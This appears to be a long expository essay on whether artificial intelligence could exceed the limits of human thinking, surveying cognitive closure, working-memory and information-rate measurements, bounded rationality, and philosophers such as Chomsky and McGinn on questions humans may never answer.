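# Whether artificial intelligence can exceed the limits of human thinking, and what that would mean for civilisation

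## What a limit to thinking is, and what exceeding one would mean

Human thinking depends on the brain, which has a fixed speed, a small working memory and a limited energy supply. The brain evolved because it helped people survive and have children, and people have only recently used it for physics or higher mathematics. Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on hardware that engineers can enlarge, copy and speed up. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether machines can go beyond the limits of human thinking. Some of the disagreement arises because "limit" and "surpass" each have several meanings. A "limit" may be something people do slowly, something no person could ever find out, or something people know but cannot make sense of. "Surpassing" humans may mean anything from adding faster to having thoughts that no human could have.

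A cognitive limit is a bound on what a mind can do that comes from the mind itself. Much ignorance has other causes. Nobody on Earth can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could an extraterrestrial with quite different faculties in the same place, as Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Likewise, if some natural process is truly random, no mind could predict its outcome with certainty. Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* lists three results that set limits for any kind of mind. Werner Heisenberg found that the more precisely an experimenter fixes an object's position, the less certain its momentum becomes. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable within it. Alan Turing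 proved that no single procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop. Machines face all three limits too, so a machine that exceeds human limits has to exceed those specific to human minds.

People who fail to solve a problem can't easily tell whether they have reached a limit. In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, the physicist Hossenfelder (2010) distinguishes between what the laws of nature forbid, what they allow but nobody could do in practice, and what is not possible yet because theory or data is missing. She concludes that nobody can be certain that an impossibility is fundamental. Every proof of impossibility in physics rests on assumptions about the world that no one can verify conclusively, and decades without progress don't rule out success next year.

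### Capacity, reach and comprehension

Limits of capacity concern how much a mind can handle and how fast. The mathematical physicist Ruelle (2022), in *The nature of properly human mathematics*, cites an old estimate that a neuron takes between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of a second to react, compared with a millionth of a second or much less for a computer's components. He puts human working memory, the store a person uses while thinking, at about seven objects. The psychologist Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, adds that a person has less than a million hours of experience to learn from in a lifetime, and that nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Engineers can give a machine the equivalent of many lifetimes of practice and then copy the result to a thousand others.

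Griffiths thinks the constraints shaped human intelligence: people learn from few examples, break problems into parts and teach one another because they have to. A machine with enough computation may not need to do any of this, but Griffiths does not infer that machines are simply better.

Limits of reach, by contrast, concern theories that no human could arrive at, however much time people had. David Wolpert, a computer scientist trained in physics, illustrates this with his dog in an essay excerpted by the Santa Fe Institute. The dog can sit on command and fetch a ball, but Wolpert suspects that it cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food came from processed rocks. More time would not help the dog. The worry is that some truths are as far beyond people as the can's origin is beyond the dog. Philosophers call this cognitive closure, and one of them, Colin McGinn, claims that it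 applies to how the brain gives rise to consciousness.

Vlerick and Boudry explain that cognitive closure is a strong claim. The obstacle must lie in the mind, it must hold in principle rather than result from a lack of money or interest, and it must be total, so that people could never produce the true theory. Nobody can give a clear example of such a theory, because any theory that someone could write down would already be within reach, so a defender of closure can at most point to an unanswered question.

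Capacity and reach are defined separately, but in practice a limit on capacity can become a limit on reach. Hossenfelder observes that people may need to solve some problems to preserve the conditions that allow anyone to keep solving problems. If a brain is too slow to solve such a problem before those conditions are lost, it cannot solve the problem at all.

People reach a limit of comprehension when they have a theory but cannot understand it. In *The end of science*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) distinguish representational access, an accurate description of some part of the world, from imaginative understanding, an intuitive grasp of that description. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube.

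A person can describe a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, without picturing it. Each corner of an ordinary cube can be written as a list of three digits, each 0 or 1, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. A tesseract's corners need four digits, so there are 16. An edge joins two corners whose lists differ in exactly one place, so four edges meet at every corner. Each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. On a square face, two of the four digits vary and the other two stay fixed. There are six ways to choose which two vary and four ways to set the others, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 faces. Mathematicians can also work out the tesseract's symmetries and the shadows it would cast in three dimensions, but Boudry and colleagues suspect that they cannot picture it as anyone can picture a cube.

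Psychologists have tested how firm this barrier is. *Perception of rigidity in three- and four-dimensional spaces* (He, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which six students viewed three-dimensional projections of slightly distorted tesseracts in a virtual-reality headset. In each pair, one tesseract rotated rigidly and the other deformed as it rotated, and the students had to say which was rigid. The researchers dropped one student who did little better than guess. Once the other five could move their heads, they were right about 90 per cent of the time, against about 97 per cent with ordinary cubes. The researchers call this "3 1/2 D perception" because they found no evidence that anyone experienced four dimensions in full.

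In one experiment, five adults practised for several weeks on a four-dimensional maze and learned to point back to its start. Five people are very few, and a later researcher objected that three-dimensional information was enough for the task. Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), who review this experiment and others in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, warn that participants may rely on cues that don't require picturing four dimensions. Training may extend what people can imagine somewhat, but nobody has shown that it lets a person see a tesseract (a four-dimensional cube).

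People can understand a theory that is false, and they can use an accurate theory without understanding it intuitively. A student can fully understand Ptolemy's false astronomy, for example, in which the Sun circles the Earth. Physicists use quantum mechanics to predict the behaviour of particles very accurately, yet many of them say they cannot make intuitive sense of a particle being in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry conclude from this that a feeling of understanding is no guide to whether a theory is true, and that bafflement alone does not prove closure.

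A proof can also be too long to understand. The four-colour theorem is easy to grasp: any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions share one. But the known proofs depend on a computer working through a great many cases. Ruelle remarks that a person may be able to check a long computer proof step by step without understanding it as a whole. Here a limit of capacity produces a limit of comprehension, because working memory holds only about seven objects.

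### The bare brain and the extended mind

All of these limits look different once people use tools. Boudry and colleagues complain that philosophers who write about human limits usually have in mind a single unaided brain. With instruments, mathematics and computers, people can detect ultraviolet light and model the climate, which an unaided brain cannot do. Physicists as a community also understand every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, the particle that completed the standard list of elementary particles, although no single physicist does.

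The phrase "extended mind" comes from philosophy. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) discuss players of Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to rotate a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to rotate it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. They press it partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that on-screen rotation used this way is part of the player's thinking. They argue the same about the notebook that Otto, an imaginary man with Alzheimer's disease, uses in place of memory.

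One objection is that real thinking belongs to the core abilities a person always carries, and that tools are extras. Clark and Chalmers concede that this core is of interest in its own right, but reply that what matters is whether a resource is reliably available when the person needs it. Boudry and colleagues point out that we can see that tools extend what people can think without settling this dispute. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* reserves "extended mind" for one person with dependable tools and uses "distributed cognition" for thinking that spans several people and their tools. Distributed cognition is the more useful concept for comparing people with machines, because most science is done by groups.

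It is much less clear whether tools extend reach as well as capacity. Wolpert (2022) calls language perhaps the most important cognitive prosthesis humanity has developed, but stresses how limited it is. He asks whether mathematics is also deeply limited, since people ultimately formulate it in human language. If it is, more paper and more colleagues would let people go further in directions already open to them, but would not open new ones. Boudry and colleagues reply, in effect, that people can combine tools without end and cannot foresee which ones they will invent, so anyone who declares a problem closed to human thought must rule out every possible combination.

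AI complicates the comparison because it can be either part of human thinking or a competitor to it. Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems, part brain and part tool, is basic to human nature. On that view, a scientist with an AI system is another extended mind, and the system's discoveries are partly hers. But a machine that works alone for a week and returns with an answer seems more like a competitor than a tool. Anyone who claims that AI has exceeded human thinking therefore has to specify whether they are comparing it with an unaided person, a person with ordinary tools, or a person with the same AI.

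### Hard limits and soft limits

A hard limit is a point past which no effort gets people any further. Boudry and colleagues compare a soft limit to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but there is no particular point at which the next step becomes impossible. They quote Max Planck, one of the founders of quantum theory, who wrote that every advance in science makes the next task harder and a division of labour more pressing.

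They think the swamp is much more likely than the wall, for both imaginative understanding and knowledge. Specialists in general relativity acquire some feel for curved space-time after years of exposure, even if it never becomes as easy as picturing a falling apple. Their other evidence is that scientists have so far found ways around obstacles that looked final. This record is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a wall would show up in it only as a problem nobody had solved yet.

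If human limits are soft, a machine can surpass people by using less time and fewer resources for each step. A machine would need a different design from the brain's to exceed a hard limit, but with that design it might do so easily.

### Three senses of "surpass"

In the weakest sense, exceeding a limit of human thinking means being better at one task, as a pocket calculator is. It multiplies two eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone can in their head, but a patient schoolchild with pencil and paper can get the same product and understand every step. Because the calculator only does arithmetic, it exceeds a limit of capacity in one narrow area, but not a limit of reach or comprehension.

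Impressive feats can belong in this class. Griffiths describes how computers solved the Rubik's cube completely, so that a huge stored table now gives a shortest solution, of at most 20 moves, from any starting position. The fastest human solvers need about 50, using methods that fit into a short booklet. The table's solutions are shorter, but it contains no idea about the cube that people could not have had.

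In a stronger sense, an AI exceeds human limits if it is better than people at nearly all tasks, including research, planning and persuasion. Writers on AI call this superintelligence when the margin over the best human minds is large. The consequences could be enormous even if the machine never had a thought that people couldn't have. A system equal to a million able researchers working day and night at a hundred times human speed would reach results centuries early, though people might in principle have reached all of them unaided.

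In the strongest sense, a machine exceeds human thinking if it can think what humans cannot. To do this it must pass a limit of reach, and being better than humans in general is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. People exceed dogs in this sense because no dog will ever have a theory of electrons, even though dogs are far better at following a scent. The Santa Fe Institute reports that Wolpert ends his essay by suggesting that people might escape their limits by meeting an alien intelligence, or by building a computer that can investigate what its makers could never comprehend.

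People can measure, at least roughly, whether an AI exceeds human thinking in the two weaker senses, because they can set the tasks and score the results. A thought beyond human reach is much harder to recognise. People could judge it only by whether its predictions came true or whether a simple program could check each step of its proof. Even if it passed such a test, it might be merely long or unfamiliar rather than beyond human reach.

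Whether anything could surpass people in the strongest sense depends on whether some things are beyond the reach of human thought. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may resemble an adding machine, with rigid bounds, while human thought resembles a universal computer, which can in principle carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If they are right, machines can surpass people only in speed, memory and numbers. Which limits apply to machines is a separate question, because they lack the constraints of a brain but are still subject to those of physics, data and mathematics. Another question is whether people will be able to follow what machines find, or will accumulate correct results that nobody understands. A final question is what people would still do and decide in a civilisation whose best thinkers were no longer human, which the Chinese science-fiction writer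 Liu Cixin discussed in 2026.

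## How the limits of the brain were measured, 1956 to 2026

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory of communication that gave psychologists a unit for measuring the mind's capacity, the bit. One bit is the amount of information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely alternatives. A choice among four takes two bits, a choice among eight takes three, and a choice among N takes log₂ N. Psychologists realised that they could treat a person like the telephone lines Shannon had in mind. They presented signals, recorded the responses and calculated how much information the person had transmitted.

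### Seven items, or four

The American psychologist George Miller collected the early results in 1956 in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one kind of experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it by its number in a set. They almost never made mistakes when the set had two or three tones, but they often did when it had five or more. Beyond about six tones, enlarging the set no longer increased the information their answers conveyed about the tone. People had similar limits when they judged loudness or the saltiness of a solution. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* puts the average over many such studies at about 2.5 bits, which corresponds to between five and six categories.

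Miller also looked at memory span, the longest list a person can repeat back straight away. People managed about nine binary digits, at one bit each, and about five words, at perhaps ten bits each. If memory held a fixed number of bits, the difference would have been much larger. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of items, or "chunks", and that a chunk can contain many bits. The psychologist Sidney Smith learned to recode binary digits in groups, so that 101 became 5, and could then repeat back about 40 binary digits.

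William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 how much chunking can improve memory. They let a chess master, a good amateur and a beginner look at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuild it from memory. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. The master had no more memory slots than the beginner, but years of play had taught him patterns that let him store several pieces in one slot.

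In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan argued that Miller's seven was too high, because people in the older experiments could group items or rehearse them silently. He found that people hold about four chunks when experimenters prevent both. In a common test, people see N coloured squares for a moment, then see one of them again and say whether its colour has changed. A person who remembers k of the squares knows the answer with probability k/N, and otherwise guesses "changed" at some rate g. She correctly reports a change with probability H = k/N + (1 − k/N)g, and wrongly reports one with probability F = (1 − k/N)g. Subtracting F from H gives k/N, so k = N(H − F). Someone who sees eight squares, catches 75 per cent of the changes and raises a false alarm 25 per cent of the time therefore remembers 8 × 0.5 = 4 squares.

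Some researchers, including Paul Bays and Masud Husain, doubt that working memory has slots. They think people spread one limited resource over everything they see, so each extra item makes the memory of the others less precise. On either account, the unaided brain holds very little at once, and Ruelle's figure of seven is probably too high.

### Bounded rationality

Simon, an economist and political scientist as well as a psychologist, had studied the limits of human decision-making. In 1955 he objected to economists' usual assumption that a decision-maker knows every option, works out every consequence and picks the best. He argued that no living thing has the knowledge or the computing power to do this. If chess players have about 30 legal moves at each turn, a player would have to examine 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences to check every line three moves deep for both sides.

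Simon proposed that people decide what would be good enough, consider options one at a time and stop at the first that qualifies. Someone selling a house, for example, sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer above it. She raises that price if good offers come easily and lowers it if none comes. Simon called this satisficing, and used "bounded rationality" for the wider idea that people reason within limits of information, time and computing power. He did not quantify these limits, but he argued that they affect the methods people use as well as how well they do. Griffiths later built on this idea.

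### Ten bits per second

The best-known recent estimate of the brain's speed comes from *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a 2024 paper in *Neuron* by the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister. They gathered existing measurements of human performance and concluded that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister start from the entropy of a person's behaviour, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th thing the person might do in the next second. Taken alone, this number is arbitrary, because an observer who records finger movements in microns will find more possible actions than one who records them in centimetres. They therefore consider only tasks with a definite goal, and count two actions as different only if the difference matters to the task. In typing, for example, they count which key is hit but ignore differences of a thousandth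 of a second in when it is hit, because these don't change the text.

An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries about one bit on average, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

Perception seems to run at about the same rate as movement, which suggests that the fingers are not the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister's evidence is blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so learning which one it is in means taking in about 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds with hardly any movement, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Solving the cube took him about as long.

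Other entries in their survey run from about 5 to 50 bits per second:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 300 seconds | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | information in the choice, divided by reaction time | about 5 |
| Listening to English | 160 words a minute, 1 bit per character | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
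| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second, 1 bit each | 28–45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | information per syllable, times syllables per second | 39 |
| Recognising objects | about half a second per object | 30–50 |

Video games give similar figures, though the calculations are rougher. Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft reach 1,000 actions a minute in battle, which is 16.7 bits per second if each action counts as one bit, a generous assumption. For Tetris, the preprint assumes up to 36 placements for each piece and three to four pieces a second, and reports about 7 bits per second. Those inputs should give 15 to 21 bits per second, since log₂ 36 is about 5.2, but the error does not change the order of magnitude.

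The senses take in far more information than the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour. One cone cell, a light receptor used for colour vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about six million of them, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second. The optic nerve carries at most about 100 million. Zheng and Meister round the sensory rate to a billion and divide it by ten, which gives a ratio of 100 million. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister calls this ratio the largest unexplained number in the field.

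At 10 bits per second, eighty years of 16-hour waking days, or about 1.7 billion seconds, add up to 17 billion bits, which is about 2 gigabytes. Zheng and Meister assume a hundred years of life without sleep and get just under 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's synapses, the junctions between its nerve cells, could store up to about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. If these figures are even roughly right, people don't live nearly long enough to fill that storage by learning.

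### What the figure leaves out

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times in 2024 that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply, *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025. But Sauerbrei accepted the case for conscious tasks and memories, which are what matter for the limits of thinking, and called it "pretty airtight".

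The ratio of 100 million between input and output is less well supported than the figure of 10 bits. The billion bits of input include everything the receptors can transmit, while the output includes only what matters to the task. If we counted only the visual input that matters to a typist's task, the letters on the page, most of the gap would disappear. Earlier estimates of the input also differ widely. *The restless brain* gives 10 billion bits per second arriving at the retina, a million leaving it and at most 100 in awareness.

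Estimates of the brain's output also depend on how it is counted. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second for speech measured by its sounds and about 13 for the same kind of speech measured by its words. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* reports a laboratory estimate of only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the ability to direct attention and choose between responses. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, Shannon warned in 1956 against applying his theory too freely in other fields. The evidence probably supports no estimate more precise than a few bits to a few dozen bits per second.

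People may also think faster than they can show. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that every existing measurement comes from someone acting through an ordinary body, so any faster inner stream of plans or meanings has yet to be measured. Jiang still finds a low figure unsurprising. A person turning a Rubik's cube makes only a few high-level choices a second, and the spinal cord, the practised hand and the cube's mechanism do the rest. Similarly, a short sentence can convey a lot because the listener already knows most of the background.

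Zheng and Meister think that people are slow largely because they pursue one line of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine candidate moves one after another. Djajapranata (2026), in *The Neuroscience of Multitasking*, reports new research showing that true multitasking is possible, contrary to what neuroscientists had long believed. Doing two things at once would raise a person's rate, but at most double it.

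### What holds a brain back physically

A brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells, and runs on about 20 watts, according to *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. This is very little power for a computing device, but it is about a fifth of the energy a person's body uses at rest, even though the brain makes up only about a fiftieth of the body's weight. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) cites an estimate by Levy and Calvert that communication, or moving signals around, takes about 95 per cent of the brain's energy and computation about 5 per cent. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has enough energy to keep only about one neuron in a hundred highly active at any moment.

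Physics would allow a brain that uses much less energy. *Brain activity and cognition* gives the minimum energy for handling one bit as kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. Simon Laughlin and colleagues found in 1998 that a synapse in a blowfly's eye uses about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, to pass on one bit, which is a few hundred thousand times the minimum.

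More neurons would need a bigger skull, and a baby's head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. A newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth comes after birth. Anthropologists long held that the pelvis limits how much the brain can grow before birth, but Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that pregnancy ends when the mother can no longer supply the growing fetus with enough energy.

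Signals in a bigger brain would also have to travel farther. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 1 to 100 metres per second, so a signal takes between 1.5 and 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. Jiang describes a proposal by Buzsáki, Logothetis and Singer that large brains maintain their timing with a small number of thick, fast fibres. These fibres take up a lot of room because the speed of an insulated fibre rises roughly in proportion to its diameter, while its cross-section rises with the square of the diameter. A fibre that is twice as fast therefore fills about four times the space.

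Space also limits how many neurons can connect directly. Linking every pair among 86 billion neurons would take about 3.7 × 10²¹ connections, and the brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Even with so few of the possible connections, the brain's wiring is more than 100,000 kilometres long, according to Hofman (2014) in *Evolution of the human brain*. He argues that a brain's capacity depends on its architecture and on how long it takes to process signals, so adding neurons increases capacity less than one might expect.

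These constraints explain why brains are not much larger or faster, but not the 10 bits per second. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about that much. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of simple decisions in monkeys, and they note that a fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000. The human prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, has as many neurons as 5,000 flies.

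"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" suggests that human thought may be slow because of how the brain evolved. The first nervous systems steered an animal towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. Thinking may have inherited this limit. Another possibility is that the neurons are busy switching the brain between thousands of small tasks a day. Neither idea has been decisively tested. If the first is right, thought is slow because of the brain's history, and a mind with a different history might not share the limit.

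### How the limits shaped human thinking

Griffiths thinks limits on time, computation and communication shaped human intelligence. These limits make one another worse. A person short of time cannot make up for it with more computation, because she has only one brain, and she cannot borrow much computation from others, because she can communicate with them only through talk, gesture and writing.

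Because people have limited time, they must learn from little data. They cannot wait to see thousands of tigers before learning to recognise one. They therefore need what computer scientists call inductive biases, which are factors other than the data that lead a learner to favour one conclusion over another. Joshua Tenenbaum's "number game" illustrates this. Told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are examples from a hidden set of numbers up to 100, most people guess powers of two. There are six such numbers from 2 upwards and 50 even numbers, so four random draws are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times likelier to produce these examples from the powers of two than from the even numbers. A set containing only those four numbers fits the data even better, but people pass over it because of an inductive bias: such a set seems unnatural to them even before they see any data.

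People set subgoals because their computing power is limited. A player with enough computing power could plan straight through to the end of a game. Griffiths thinks this is why some machine moves seemed alien to Go experts, who could recognise no intermediate aim in them. Limited communication explains language and institutions such as scientific journals, which let a group know more than any member could learn in a lifetime.

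Griffiths's account explains the form of human intelligence better than it explains why that intelligence exists. He acknowledges that all animals face the same three limits, yet only humans developed human intelligence, so something else must have set them apart.

Ruelle makes a similar argument about mathematics. Mathematicians organise what they know around named concepts, such as "group" or "compact space", instead of listing the consequences of their axioms one by one. These concepts usually appear nowhere in the axioms. In Miller's terms, they are very good chunks. Ruelle attributes this way of working to a slow brain with a small working memory, which has to pack a lot of content into a short phrase.

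Some short mathematical statements have only enormously long proofs. Ruelle traces this to Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will stop. If one could calculate, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, a computer could search every proof up to that length for one showing that a given program stops. If it found none, the program would run for ever. Turing showed that no such method exists, so the maximum cannot be calculated. Ruelle expects progress per mathematician to slow as proofs lengthen. A proof of the odd order theorem, a result about groups, seemed very long in 1963 at 255 pages, but the later classification of finite simple groups takes up 10,000 to 20,000 pages.

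Ruelle concludes that human mathematics is a rather small part of the whole of mathematics. This seems right, but it is harder to say how much of its character is specifically human. Any mind with finite memory benefits from naming the things it uses often, so a machine might well invent concepts too, perhaps different from human ones.

### From slow to unable

None of these measurements shows that there is a thought people cannot have. Suppose a page of proof has 3,000 characters and each carries one bit. The classification of finite simple groups, at about 15,000 pages, then contains 45 million bits, which take about 1,250 hours to read at 10 bits per second. Understanding the proof takes far longer, but still fits easily into a working life. A proof of a billion pages would take one person about 180 lifetimes just to read. A large group could divide it up, but a long enough proof would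 be too much for the group as well.

The rate also does not measure how deep a thought can go. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and picks one of 30 moves has produced about five bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, whether the move is terrible or brilliant. A physicist who spends ten years on one short equation has an even lower rate.

Small working memory comes closer to putting ideas out of reach. In 2005, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked 30 people experienced in interpreting statistics to make sense of graphs in which several variables affected one another. They coped with three variables, did worse with four, and did no better than chance with five. But the test measured only what people could hold in their heads at once. With paper, a person can break a relation among five variables into steps. Turing assumed in 1936 that a human calculator takes in only a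 limited number of symbols at a time, yet his analysis still allowed that person to carry out any computation that follows fixed rules, given enough paper and time. However, a person can follow the steps without seeing how they fit together, and someone who never sees that may never think of the idea in the first place.

Biases may be a more serious obstacle than speed or memory. In Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematics of learning from evidence, a learner gives each hypothesis a starting probability, then multiplies its odds by how much better it predicts each observation than its rivals do. A very low starting probability corresponds to a soft limit, because a hypothesis that starts at one in a million reaches roughly even odds after six observations that each favour it tenfold. A starting probability of zero corresponds to cognitive closure, because no evidence can raise it. Measuring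 how fast people type or how many squares they remember cannot show whether human brains give any true theory a starting probability of zero.

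## Philosophers on questions humans may never answer, 1975 to 2020

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the American linguist Noam Chomsky argued that people can build rich theories from little evidence because their biology makes only certain hypotheses available to them. He suggested that the same biology may exclude other hypotheses that are true. The effect would be similar if human brains gave a true theory a starting probability of zero, since no amount of evidence could then lead people to believe it. The philosopher Colin McGinn quotes Chomsky's passage in *The Problem of Philosophy* (1994) and builds on it to claim that people cannot explain consciousness.

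### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky took language as his model. Young children master an intricate grammar in a few years from fragments of speech, and he explained this by proposing an inborn language faculty that already contains the general principles of human grammar. The same faculty would make it hard for a child to learn a language built on quite different principles.

Noam Chomsky divided open scientific questions into problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot. He suggested that the everyday use of language may be a mystery. Linguists can describe the rules a speaker knows, but they can say very little about why she chooses one sentence rather than another. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) notes that no amount of training will get a rat through a maze based on prime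 numbers, because rats lack the concept. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan named this outlook "the new mysterianism". Chomsky thinks "truism" would be a better name, at least for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and an embryo whose genes imposed no constraints would become a shapeless blob. He expects that the genes that make some kinds of thinking possible also rule out others. This argument makes it likely that human thought has limits, but it doesn't show where they are.

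The 1975 passage also describes a milder limit. People may be able to reach some theories in principle, but nobody does in practice because the human mind tries too many other ideas first. A mind built differently might think of such a theory at once. Centuries of human failure to answer a question would not show which of the two limits was responsible.

### Finite minds and evolved minds

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any finite thinking system has built-in structure that restricts what it can represent. He concluded that there must be thoughts that people are "unequipped to think" (quoted by Boudry and colleagues), and he dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. Fodor didn't appeal to evolution or neurons, so his argument applies to any finite mind.

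The physicist David Deutsch holds that human progress is unbounded. Chomsky replied that something can be infinite and still leave things out. A speaker with a finite vocabulary and a finite set of rules can produce infinitely many sentences, so a finite structure can have unlimited powers. But English, though infinite, doesn't include Greek, Chomsky wrote, and the infinite set of whole numbers leaves out real numbers such as the square root of two.

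The example of the real numbers can be made into a proof that every language leaves something out. Anyone can put all the finite descriptions in a given language in a numbered list, with the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no numbered list can include every real number, so some real numbers have no description in that language. A richer language would describe some of them but leave out others. This supports Fodor, but scientists have no need to single out these numbers, and the proof does not show that any explanation people want is beyond them.

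The psychologist Steven Pinker gave an evolutionary version of the argument in *How the Mind Works* (1997). Natural selection produces quick solutions that are good enough for an animal's surroundings, and it doesn't favour abilities the animal doesn't need. Our ancestors could have children without understanding the universe, so Pinker saw no reason to expect that their brains could understand all of it. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher instead used evolution to argue that the world must be intelligible, because intelligence could not have evolved in a world that made no sense to intelligent creatures.

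Neither argument settles much, because Rescher's covers only the parts of the world that affected survival, such as weather, prey and rivals, and Pinker's would have led people to expect far less science than there is. Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting the Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors might have reported that humans had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects and would never understand curved space-time. They would have been wrong, even though human biology has changed little since then.

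McGinn (1993), in *Problems in Philosophy*, accepts that physics is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes. He finds this astonishing and warns that a by-product still depends on what the original ability was for. If an animal's reasoning had evolved only to help it find its way through tunnels, nobody would expect it to understand flight. People could extend their practical knowledge of how objects move in space into physics, but McGinn sees no such path from practical knowledge to a theory of consciousness.

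### What a dog cannot think

McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* gave the standard definition of cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to grasping that property or understanding that theory. His example was a monkey, whose mind is closed to the property of being an electron. Later writers, including Vlerick and Boudry, used a dog instead.

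McGinn suggests that whatever explains consciousness may be as ordinary as electrons, and as far beyond people as electrons are beyond a dog. A dog in a house with electric lamps may learn that a click comes before the light, and a patient owner could teach it to press the switch. But the lamp lights up because electrons move in the wire, and the dog can't see or smell an electron. It presumably can't form the idea of something it could never perceive, though that doesn't make electrons strange or supernatural. McGinn calls a mind like the dog's Humean, after the philosopher David Hume, who thought that all ideas are copies of sense impressions.

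The comparison is imperfect because people ask how the brain produces consciousness, while the dog doesn't wonder why the lamp lights up. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 2017 that anyone who states a question and declares it unanswerable has given others a topic to investigate, and they may well find the answer.

McGinn had already considered whether a mind could recognise a question it couldn't answer. In one of his examples, a creature with a Humean mind might notice that the pressure of a gas in a sealed container rises with its temperature, and wonder whether this had to happen. To find out, it would need the idea of molecules, which it cannot form. McGinn also imagined people who cannot conceive of gaps inside solid objects. They would always be puzzled about how anything can be compressed, and their philosophers might decide that compression was a miracle. These examples show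 that being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to answer it. They don't contradict Dennett, who claimed only that an attempt to answer might succeed.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn assumes that some natural property, which he calls P, explains how the brain gives rise to consciousness. He then considers two ways people might discover P.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues that introspection, or attending to one's own experience, tells a person what pain is like but not how pain depends on the brain. He adds an argument about bats, which draws on Thomas Nagel's work. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of finding its way by echoes. People could understand that explanation only if they knew what the experience is like, and McGinn thinks only creatures with similar experiences can know this. If he is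 right, people cannot reach a complete theory, but they might still be able to explain human consciousness.

The other way is to study the brain. We perceive things as having sizes, shapes and positions, and McGinn cannot think of any such feature that would explain why a brain has experiences. He accepts that scientists discover things they can't perceive, such as molecules, which they first conceived of by imagining much smaller versions of familiar objects. But scientists introduce a new property only when they need it to explain their data, and he thinks purely physical properties will always be enough to explain physical data about the brain. Brain research would therefore never give anyone a reason to introduce P.

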